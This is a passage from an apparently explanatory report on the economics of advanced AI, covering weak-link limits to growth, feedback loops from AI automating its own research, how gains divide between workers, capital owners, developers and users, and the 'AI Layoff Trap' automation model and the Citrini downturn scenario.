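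Past automation was also rapid in places, yet growth stayed near 2 per cent. When machines make a task very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements matter less. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects growth to accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links that limit output, so the large gains would come late.

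How late an explosion in growth would come depends heavily on the pace of automation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) quotes figures from the Jones and Tonetti paper that put output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti also include a much faster scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

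People who reply that automation will come sooner accept the weak-link argument but dispute its timing. Erdil and Besiroglu go further by considering AI that can flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks. If it can replace them in every task, no human weak link remains. They also complain that people who predict bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth those bottlenecks would still allow. This complaint is reasonable for many versions of the argument, though Jones and Tonetti do put numbers on theirs. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, and they warn against confidence in the estimate.

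The elasticity is also disputed. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in the Anthropic model, a value that goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They report that other estimates fall on both sides of one, and that Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 0.5. An elasticity of one or more would defeat the weak-link argument, but it is hard to believe for the economy as a whole, since unlimited legal advice does not make up for a lack of food. The past offers less guidance about how quickly the last tasks will be automated. In slides for a talk in January 2026, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks people automate next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. They connect this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do well at what people find hard and badly at what people find easy. If that pattern continues, the last tasks may include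 ordinary physical ones, such as tidying a cluttered room.

Korinek and colleagues class 62.4 per cent of American employment as cognitive. In the 100-worker economy, if AI did all of that work in unlimited quantities and people did the rest, output could rise to at most 7.1 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5. This one-time gain would equal growth of 30 per cent a year for about seven and a half years, or 10 per cent a year for about twenty. Erdil and Besiroglu use the possibility of such a temporary surge as one of their three arguments for explosive growth. For growth to continue at these rates, machines would need to do physical work too.

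The weak-link argument also raises a safety concern, because making a chain much stronger requires strengthening nearly all its links, while breaking one is enough to do great damage. Jones points out that a criminal could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Weak links may therefore delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward some of its risks, and a developer could be running serious risks years before the economy produces the gains that might justify them.

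### AI research that improves AI

AI research is where a feedback loop could be fastest, because a developer can put an improved system to work on the next one almost immediately. Better chips, by contrast, need years of manufacturing and construction. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how the loop arises from an idea equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the symbols used above, it is

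dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − φ)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. If AI does all the research, L equals the available computing power C multiplied by A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting C × A for L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − φ)

With computing power fixed, progress accelerates if the exponent on A is above one, that is, if λ/φ is above one. This ratio, the return to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

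In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of the return for three subfields of AI research. These range from 1.2 to 1.9, far above the 0.32 for the American economy. If AI did all the research, the return stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan has more than twenty co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They call the evidence preliminary and the data limited.

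Full automation is still some way off. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper also came out in September 2026, ask whether the loop can already sustain itself at the present stage. They multiply three numbers:

1. the return to research effort;
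2. the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI;
3. the increase in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

AI progress accelerates, even without more human researchers or computing power, if the product of two numbers is above one: the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort (the return to research), and the percentage gain in research effort from 1 per cent more efficiency. The return to research is taken to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining the results of many benchmarks, and a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to it. For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to roughly triple research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

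The best available estimate of the actual increase in productivity is about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. In a later staff survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

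This is consistent with the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues describe a future in which AI does all the research, so doubling its efficiency doubles the research workforce. Today, doubling its efficiency has a smaller effect because people still do much of the work. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but they think the newest systems are probably getting close. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each extra point to grow.

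The 15 per cent threshold is quite uncertain because it is based on an estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate of tenfold across the whole process of building a model. That would put the return to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent implied by Anthropic's survey. An estimate of 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scale would instead raise the threshold to about 18 per cent. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the estimated return and raise the threshold. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The best reading of the evidence is that the threshold has not yet been reached, but it would be unwise to plan on that basis.

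Tadepalli's model does not assume that AI will ever do all the research. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. If only the second improves, the remaining human tasks hold research back, as in the table above. If only the first improves, developers have to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, but it can happen even if some human tasks always remain, provided that their share shrinks quickly. This is probably the best answer to the weak-link argument, because it makes the outcome depend on the speed of these improvements, which researchers can try to measure, rather than on whether any weak links remain.

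Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed one for progress to become explosive. The efficiency estimate is barely above one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress explodes in 49 per cent of the simulations that account for these uncertainties. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

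Those shortages could prevent an explosion. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause one if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether experiments need to grow that much. A lack of training data could also slow progress, since internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but biology still depends on slow and expensive experiments.

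A loop can also run out of things to improve. If a training process has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, cutting one step's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls until AI gets better at the step holding it back.

Training time is another limit, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord shows that progress cannot reach a singularity if each cycle of improvement takes a fixed time, however large the improvements are. At three months per generation, there are only four generations a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, because each generation could improve on the last by a larger factor. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A × log A, growth keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite. No real process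 reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S-shape eventually, though nobody knows how far above today's level it would flatten.

People may also decide to slow the process down. Erdil and Besiroglu regard regulation as a credible obstacle to explosive growth, but think it would generally need lasting worldwide coordination despite strong incentives to build AI. Local opposition has had some effect without any coordination. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

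### From faster research to faster growth

Explosive progress in AI research need not cause explosive economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. AI could become superhuman at optimising code, where it can quickly test whether a change works, while remaining mediocre at managing a building site. It could then solve old mathematical problems and discover some new materials with hardly any change in GDP growth. Narrow abilities could still lead to broad ones, for example if a system working on a benchmark discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples.

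Higher economic output can also feed back into AI research by paying for more chips and data. This loop already operates inside AI companies, whose revenue and investment grow as their models improve. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calculation, partly because it is slower, so their result does not show whether research and spending together could sustain an acceleration.

Research adds so little in the Anthropic scenarios mainly because of how the model funds it. The share of GDP spent on research follows a fixed schedule, with or without AI, so AI raises the research budget only by raising GDP. If GDP is 5 per cent higher, research input is also 5 per cent higher, and productivity growth rises from 1.00 to at most 1.05 per cent a year. In the extreme scenario, the extra research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 per cent, but this would take decades.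 Korinek and colleagues also choose the productivity gains from AI in advance, so better ideas do not improve AI within the model. They say that any gains from AI improving itself are "hard-coded" into those choices.

The model's idea equation would allow a much larger effect. If AI multiplied research input tenfold, the stock of ideas would at first grow by about 17 per cent a year instead of 1.67, and it would eventually be about 2.2 times as large as it would otherwise have been. AI might not be able to supply that much research across the whole economy, because laboratories and clinical trials also involve tasks that it cannot yet do. The effect in the published scenarios is small because of what they assume about research budgets, so it is weak evidence against either feedback loop.

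## Who receives the gains: workers, owners, developers and users

Income from production goes to workers and to the owners of assets such as machines, buildings, land and software. The workers' portion, called the labour share, is about 60 per cent in the United States. AI can shrink the labour share and still leave workers better off if total income grows fast enough.

### Wages and capital income up to 2030

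In the Anthropic scenarios, Korinek and colleagues use a simple rule to divide a gain. Whatever AI adds to productivity must show up either as higher wages or as a higher rental price of capital, which is what a firm pays to use a machine or a building for a year:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in rental price ≈ gain in TFP

In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by about 3 per cent. If the rental price doesn't change, workers get the whole gain and wages rise by about 5.5 per cent. If the rental price rises by 4.6 per cent, wages rise by only 1.9 per cent.

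The rental price of capital depends on how quickly the economy can add more of it. AI makes firms want more machines and data centres, and while these are scarce their owners can charge more for them. Once builders catch up with demand, owners have to compete for customers, so the rental price falls back and the gain moves to wages. The faster the capital stock grows, therefore, the more of the gain goes to workers rather than owners.

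In the extreme scenario, builders have not caught up by 2030, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Capital income is 81 per cent higher than it would be without AI, while labour income is only 0.5 per cent higher, so owners receive almost all of the extra output. Korinek and colleagues also ran the scenario with a capital stock that responds more slowly, and with one that responds without limit. The table shows their results in dollars for an economy that would produce $100 without AI, of which workers would get $60 and owners $40.

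| | Slow response | Main version | Unlimited response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital above the path without AI | 34% | 56% | 82% |
| Total income | $121 | $132 | $143 |
| Workers' income | $50 | $60 | $70 |
| Owners' income | $71 | $73 | $73 |
| Average wage against the path without AI | −9% | +10% | +30% |

Owners get almost the same in every column, while workers' income varies by $20. However, the table doesn't subtract the cost of replacing capital as it wears out. Owners have less capital to replace with a slow response, so they keep about $48 after this cost, compared with $41 with an unlimited response. If the main version's $65 trillion of new capital is implausibly high, the slow column is more accurate. In that column, the average worker earns less than without AI, even though the economy produces a fifth more.

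Automation can lower wages even when it saves little, because the whole wage bill for the automated task moves to capital. Suppose a firm replaces $100 of clerical work with software that costs $95. The economy gains $5, the owners of the software and its computers take in $95, and the clerks lose $100 in wages. The clerks then look for jobs elsewhere, which pushes down wages there.

The averages also combine very different outcomes for different workers. In the main version of the extreme scenario, wages are 11.5 per cent lower than without AI in cognitive occupations and 34 per cent higher in all others. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else much better off. Compensation is much harder when AI saves little on the work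 it takes over. In a case with the substantial scenario's capabilities, more automation and capital that responds slowly, compensation would use up 84 per cent of the gain in GDP.

### When AI can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how wages change as AI approaches the ability to do everything that people can. In their model, AI automates tasks in order of the computing power they need, starting with the least. Wages depend on how quickly automation advances relative to the growth of capital. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, while new capital raises them by increasing what machines produce, which makes the work that only people can do more valuable.

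Wages can rise through most of the process of automation and then fall quickly. In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, measured by the work each can do. Wages rise until machines can do about four-fifths of all tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. By the end, so few tasks still need people that some workers have to compete directly with machines, and they earn what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

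With the paper's parameter values, capital grows by 18 per cent a year in the long run if nothing else holds it back. The outcome then depends on what fraction of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year:

- Up to 9 per cent, wages grow at twice the rate of automation. At 1 per cent, wages and output both grow by about 2 per cent a year, much as they have in the past.
- Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but more slowly than output. At 12 per cent, wages grow by 12 per cent a year and output by 18.
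- Above 18 per cent, wages collapse and then stay flat, and the labour share goes to zero.

The paper states that the labour share of income tends to one in the middle range. This seems to be a slip, because with wages growing by 12 per cent a year and the economy by 18 per cent, the labour share must fall towards zero, even though workers would keep getting richer.

These cases assume that some human tasks always remain. If machines eventually take over all of them, wages collapse however much people save. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before it is complete, and when it takes five, they collapse after about three. With the parameter values used, wages end up nearly two-thirds below their starting level, at what workers could produce without machines. In a fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones.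 Wages also collapse in that scenario, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Restrepo (2025) also finds that the labour share goes to zero, but is more optimistic about wages. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and further growth comes from adding computers. Wages approach the opportunity cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. For example, if the chips that could do an hour of an accountant's work would earn $40 doing something else, the accountant can charge about $40 for that hour. Some supplementary jobs may stay human because the chips are more valuable in other work. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion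 that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason.

According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), total wages in Restrepo's model never fall below their level before AGI. This is hard to reconcile with Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages collapse because much of a worker's wage comes from having capital to work with, and the worker loses that advantage once the capital can do the job alone. Restrepo's result probably holds only if workers keep something like the tools they have now. In both models, wages become a vanishing share of a vast economy, but that share is worth at least as much as people earn today in Restrepo's model and less in Korinek and Suh's.

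A zero labour share also requires machines to take over every essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy where physical work always receives a fixed fraction of spending and only people can do an essential part of it. If that fraction is 20 per cent, labour receives 20 per cent of income no matter how much computing power there is. If the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work is instead below one, as the weak-link argument assumes, labour's share would rise as cognitive work became abundant.

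*Some Simple Economics of AGI* objects that the true bottleneck is checking what AI does, so people will still be needed to set goals, verify results and accept liability. But Restrepo defines AGI as able to do all economically valuable work, which includes checking. People may be needed to accept liability for longer, because a society can require a human signature even when a machine could do the job. Korinek and Suh make a similar point about priests and judges, and find that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible.

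### Who owns the capital

If most income goes to capital, people's incomes depend mainly on what they own. Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster, argue in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this would make inequality extreme. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital has lowered the return on it and raised wages. For example, a third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands. Robots that need no workers would stop returns from falling in this way, because each new robot would stay useful however many there already were.

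The distribution of income would then come to resemble that of wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from zero, where everyone has the same amount, to one, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households hold about half of their wealth in property, typically their own homes, and cheap homes contribute little to building robots or running data centres.

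Small savers may not be able to buy into the best investments. Private firms hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000, and many AI start-ups are open only to large investors. If these investors keep earning and saving more than everyone else, their share of income will keep rising. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit inequality.

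In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a long way but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. He argues that this requires one of two extreme conditions. Either machines can replace people perfectly in everything, or capital grows without limit, which happens only if its return always stays high enough to persuade people to save more. The second condition is hard to meet because fast progress makes equipment obsolete. If savers want a return of 4 per cent a year and a $100,000 robot loses a tenth of its value annually, the robot has to earn $14,000 a year to be worth buying. If better robots make it lose 40 per cent instead, it has to earn $44,000. Investment could therefore stop when capital receives 60, 70 or 80 per cent of income.

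This is a good objection to the end point, but it weakens the rest of the argument less. If capital received 80 per cent of income, ownership would still determine most of what people got. A limit on capital growth would not necessarily protect wages either. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, production also needs minerals in fixed supply, which eventually stops capital from growing. Wages still fall to the return on capital, and sooner than they otherwise would. The owners of the minerals receive a constant tenth of output.

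According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the analyst Ben Thompson expects people to find new kinds of valued work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them. Farm machinery left many tasks that only people could do, so the precedent is weaker for AI that can also do the new work. Thompson also doubts that today's property law would survive if AI did everything, and nobody can count on inheriting a robot factory unless property rights are enforced.

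### Developers against users

AI developers could receive a small share of income even if capital receives a large one. Owners of chip factories, data centres and firms that use AI also receive capital income, and developers have to compete with each other for the rest.

The tenancy checks from the first section show how competition passes gains to customers. The developer made $30,000 a year, about 5 per cent of the total gain. If a rival with an equally good model forces the price of each of the 5,000 checks down from $10 to $5, a dollar above the running cost, the developer's profit drops to $5,000 and the tenants gain the other $25,000. The town is as well off as before, but the developer captures less than 1 per cent of the gain.

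Past innovators captured similarly small shares. In a 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American non-farm business kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. The figure is an average, so a few innovators could still have been very profitable.

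AI could follow this pattern, since the price of a given level of ability has dropped very fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. It fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Developers can still charge a premium for abilities that nobody else offers, but only until rivals catch up.

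Some of those rivals publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Xiaomi says its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released in September 2026, scores 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58. That gap is large enough to justify a higher price for difficult work, but for simpler work, a free model that is good enough limits what anyone can charge.

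Graylin (2026) argues in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that this competition will disappoint investors who expect the first company with AGI to collect the pay of the workers it replaces. Graylin, a technology investor and researcher, puts that pay at about $30 trillion a year worldwide for white-collar work. He cites a share-offering document from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, that describes a potential market of $28.5 trillion, about 80 per cent of it in business applications. Because the world spends only $5 to $6 trillion a year on information technology and software, Graylin infers that the rest must be wages. But if AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, he says, competition will bring the price of a $4 loaf down towards 40 cents, and the prices of legal advice and computer code will fall in the same way.

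Graylin cites a study he co-wrote of 51 successful uses of AI in business, in which one group of firms reported a median productivity gain of 71 per cent. He says that the firms capture this gain and the developers do not. A productivity figure cannot show that, because it leaves out what the firms paid for the AI and how much of the gain they passed on to their customers. Ruan makes a similar point about trials of AI for writing and customer support, which found gains but did not show how workers, firms and consumers divided them.

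Graylin also compares today's developers with Cisco, which made equipment for the early internet. Cisco's shares lost 86 per cent of their value after March 2000 and took until December 2025 to recover, even though its revenue kept growing. Cisco did capture a return from the internet, but investors who bought at the peak had paid for a much bigger one, so the comparison is a useful warning about overpaying for shares.

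Developers' revenue is growing very fast. Graylin puts Anthropic's revenue at $44 billion a year in May 2026, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that it had passed $65 billion. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about that figure. These figures are revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year, so they can overstate what a company will receive if demand slows.

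Much of the revenue goes to suppliers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want 10 per cent a year, that spending has to earn roughly $220 billion a year before the cost of electricity and staff. This is well above the reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though the data centres also serve many other customers. Some of the money also circulates between AI companies and their investors. Graylin reports that gains on stakes in private AI companies made up nearly 60 per cent of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026, and these AI companies buy computing power from their investors.

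It is too early to say whether AI developers will capture a larger share of the gains than the 2 per cent in Nordhaus's estimate. Falling prices and open-weight models suggest that their share won't be much larger. But a developer whose AI sped up its own research might get so far ahead that no competitor could undercut it, which few past innovators managed.

The share of the gains that a developer captures would matter a great deal to its decision to deploy. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to the world's income after all costs. A developer that captures 2 per cent receives $200 billion a year, and one that captures 20 per cent receives $2 trillion. If these incomes are permanent, at a discount rate of 5 per cent they are worth $4 trillion and $40 trillion respectively. If creating the system cost $10 trillion, only the second developer would profit, although the total gain to the world,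 worth $200 trillion, would be 20 times the cost in both cases.

If the developer holds back the finished system for a year of safety tests, the world loses $10 trillion of income, but the developer loses only $200 billion. If a rival releases an equally good system in the meantime, the world loses almost nothing, but the developer still loses its $200 billion and perhaps its customers for good. The developer bases its decision on the return it captures, which may be a small part of the total gain and can disappear even when the total gain does not.

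## Whether the gains need human customers

A firm earns a return only if it can sell what it makes, and most of what an economy sells goes to households that live on wages. Many people have concluded that companies will destroy their own market if they replace their workers with AI. Profits could well fall for this reason in particular industries, and perhaps across a whole economy for some years if governments and central banks did nothing. Losing these customers is much less likely to limit what highly capable AI can produce, since owners, governments, firms and possibly AI systems can buy things too.

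### A game between five firms

The most careful version of the argument is in *The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Gerry Tsoukalas, who teaches information systems at Boston University. The paper models identical firms that compete for the same customers. Each firm decides how many of its jobs to give to AI to maximize its own profit.

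Suppose five firms each employ 100 workers at $60,000 a year, and AI can do each job for $30,000. A worker who loses a job gets $10,000 from other work or benefits, and so is $50,000 worse off. Workers spend 80 per cent of their income on the five firms' products, so each automated job reduces the firms' combined sales by $40,000.

The firms share the market equally, so the one that automates the job loses $8,000 of those sales and its four rivals together lose the other $32,000. The firm saves $30,000 and comes out $22,000 ahead. But if all five firms each automate one such job, each saves $30,000, loses $40,000 in sales, and ends up $10,000 behind.

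If other customers spend a fixed $26 million a year with the five firms, each firm makes $4 million as long as all five keep their workers. The table shows what one firm earns if it automates all its jobs or none of them.

| Rivals that automate | Profit if the firm keeps its workers | Profit if it automates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.0m | $6.2m |
| 1 | $3.2m | $5.4m |
| 2 | $2.4m | $4.6m |
| 3 | $1.6m | $3.8m |
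| 4 | $0.8m | $3.0m |

Automating earns the firm $2.2 million more in every row. Economists would call automating a dominant strategy, because it is the best choice whatever the other firms do. All five firms therefore automate and make $3 million each, a quarter less than if none of them had. They may all understand this, but a firm that held back alone would make only $0.8 million.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them. If *s* is the saving per job, *ℓ* the sales that each automated job removes and *N* the number of firms, this happens when

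ℓ/N < s < ℓ

A monopolist would bear the whole $40,000 loss, so it would keep its workers. With two firms, each would bear only $20,000, so both would automate. The problem is therefore worst in markets with many competitors, where each firm bears very little of the loss.

Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so Falk and Tsoukalas add an integration cost that rises with each job. Suppose it rises steadily from zero for a firm's first job to $40,000 for its last, and that workers who lose their jobs now find others paying $35,000. Each automated job then removes $20,000 of sales, of which the firm itself loses $4,000. The firm keeps automating until the integration cost uses up its private gain:

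($30,000 − $4,000) ÷ $40,000 = 65 per cent of jobs

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop much earlier:

($30,000 − $20,000) ÷ $40,000 = 25 per cent of jobs

At 25 per cent automation, each firm makes $125,000 more than it would with none. At 65 per cent, it makes $195,000 less. So in the model, firms benefit from some automation but do too much of it.

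Better AI can make this worse. If AI produces 20 per cent more per job than a person, the first job that a firm automates wins it about $16,000 in sales from its rivals. This gives each firm an extra reason to automate, but the gains cancel out once every firm has done the same. A lower price for AI doesn't change the gap between the two percentages, because it raises both equally.

Falling wages limit automation only partly. As layoffs push wages down, replacing a worker saves less. In the original five-firm case, automation would stop being profitable once wages fell to about $34,600, if those who lost their jobs still recovered a sixth of the wage. By then, the workers who kept their jobs would have lost over 40 per cent of their income and would be spending less.

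### What the model leaves out

When all five firms automate, total spending on their products drops from $50 million to $30 million. The firms still produce as much as before and sell all of it, because in the model prices fall as far as needed, in this case by 40 per cent. The other customers, who still spend $26 million, now get 87 per cent of the goods instead of 52 per cent.

The model therefore describes a loss of wages and profits, but not of output. Falk and Tsoukalas measure that loss in dollars and do not count what the other customers gain from lower prices. They acknowledge a similar limitation in their result about better AI, saying they do not claim that more productive AI reduces welfare overall.

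The model also leaves out what AI suppliers do with their revenue. In the example, the five firms pay them $15 million a year, and none of it comes back as spending on the firms' products. If the suppliers' staff and shareholders spent just over a third of it on those products, automating every job would raise the firms' profits. The omission is reasonable for a single industry that buys its AI from far away, but it is hard to justify for a whole economy, because one person's spending is another's income.

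Falk and Tsoukalas do let the firms' own shareholders spend some of their profits in the same market. But this spending can't fully replace the five firms' lost sales, because the firms lose $40,000 in sales and save only $30,000. Falk and Tsoukalas argue, correctly, that a model with many industries would show a bigger problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. But such a model would also have to include the AI suppliers and everyone they pay.

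### Which policies work in the model

A policy changes a firm's decision only if it changes the difference between the two profit columns in the table.

| Policy | Effect on automation in the model |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | None, because sales rise equally whether or not the firm automates |
| Tax on profits | None. At 25 per cent, a firm whose rivals keep their workers still prefers $4.65m to $3.0m |
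| Retraining | Less automation, and none beyond what suits the firms as a group if workers recover their full income |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Somewhat less, because workers spend part of the money with the same firms |
| Voluntary agreement between firms | None that lasts, because each firm gains $22,000 per job by breaking it |
| Tax on each automated job | Removes the excess entirely if the tax equals the rivals' lost sales |

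In the five-firm case, the correct tax is $32,000 per job, the amount that rivals lose. A tax like this, which charges people for the harm they do to others, is called a Pigouvian tax. The firms would not share profits voluntarily, because only 16 cents of every dollar a firm gave its workers would come back to it as sales.

All this depends on what happens to workers who lose their jobs. If they soon move into better-paid work, automation increases spending, firms automate too little, and the right policy is a subsidy. Falk and Tsoukalas think these workers are more likely to lose income, because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. That is good evidence about those workers, but it doesn't settle what will happen with AI. A government would have to estimate how job losses from AI will affect workers' earnings before it knew whether to tax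 or subsidise automation. A tax in one country could also push automation abroad, according to Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”*.

The Truth International's *AI Study Warns Mass Automation Could Trigger Global Economic Collapse* and Planet Earth & Beyond's *Our AI Fears Have Been Confirmed* both call the paper peer-reviewed, but there is no sign that it has been. The research catalogue EconPapers lists it among preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. HRD's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* correctly calls it a working paper, and Boston University's announcement names no journal.

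The wording has probably changed since March as well. The original abstract states that "only" an automation tax can remove the excess, but Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI* quotes a version without "only". According to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*, Tsoukalas has said that the paper does not predict an economic crash.

### When output falls too

*Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, presents a model in which automation can reduce output itself. It is an overlapping-generations model, in which people work and save when young and live on their savings when old. Some of the young write software, which keeps working after they have finished. If software starts to last longer, programmers enjoy a boom at first, but demand for new programmers then falls, and so do their wages.

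Young workers' savings pay for the next generation's machines and buildings, so when wages fall, they save less and the next generation has less capital. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which $60 goes to young workers who save half. The next generation then has $30 of capital. If automation raises output to $110 but cuts wages to $50, the next generation has $25. Output can eventually fall below its starting level, and each generation can be worse off than the one before.

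Benzell and his co-authors describe this as smart machines undermining their customer base. In their model, however, everything the economy makes is still sold, and the shortage is of savings. Their result is therefore better evidence that production may need people to finance it than that it needs people to buy things. They find that carefully targeted transfers between generations can prevent the decline.

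### The Citrini scenario and the replies to it

The idea reached the financial markets on 22 February 2026, when the investment research firm Citrini published a fictional memo dated June 2028. Citrini's founder, James Van Geelen, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. Brady (2026) summarises their question as what happens if AI is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". In the memo, AI has replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38 per cent. Fortune (2026) reports that the memo also uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but hardly circulates among people.

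The memo's preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", so its figures are hypothetical. Investors may have taken it more seriously, since Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that it contributed to a fall in share prices that week.

Two days after the memo appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which relies on the accounting rule that every sale is also a purchase. If output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. Money that firms no longer pay in wages goes to owners, who can spend it, invest it or pay it in tax. Cingari's *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (2026) reports similar replies from other economists.

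Under the rule, output can't keep growing while total spending collapses, but an economy can still slump, because output can fall until it matches what people are willing to spend. Suppose an economy produces $100 worth of goods and pays $60 to workers, who spend all of it, and $40 to owners, who spend 40 per cent of it. Households then buy $76 worth of goods and firms invest the other $24.

Suppose AI reduces the workers' share to 45 per cent, as in the extreme Anthropic scenario. At the same level of output, households buy only $67 worth, so investment has to rise to $33 for firms to sell everything. If it stays at $24, firms have unsold goods and cut production, which reduces incomes and spending further. Sales and purchases match again once output has fallen by more than a quarter, to about $73.

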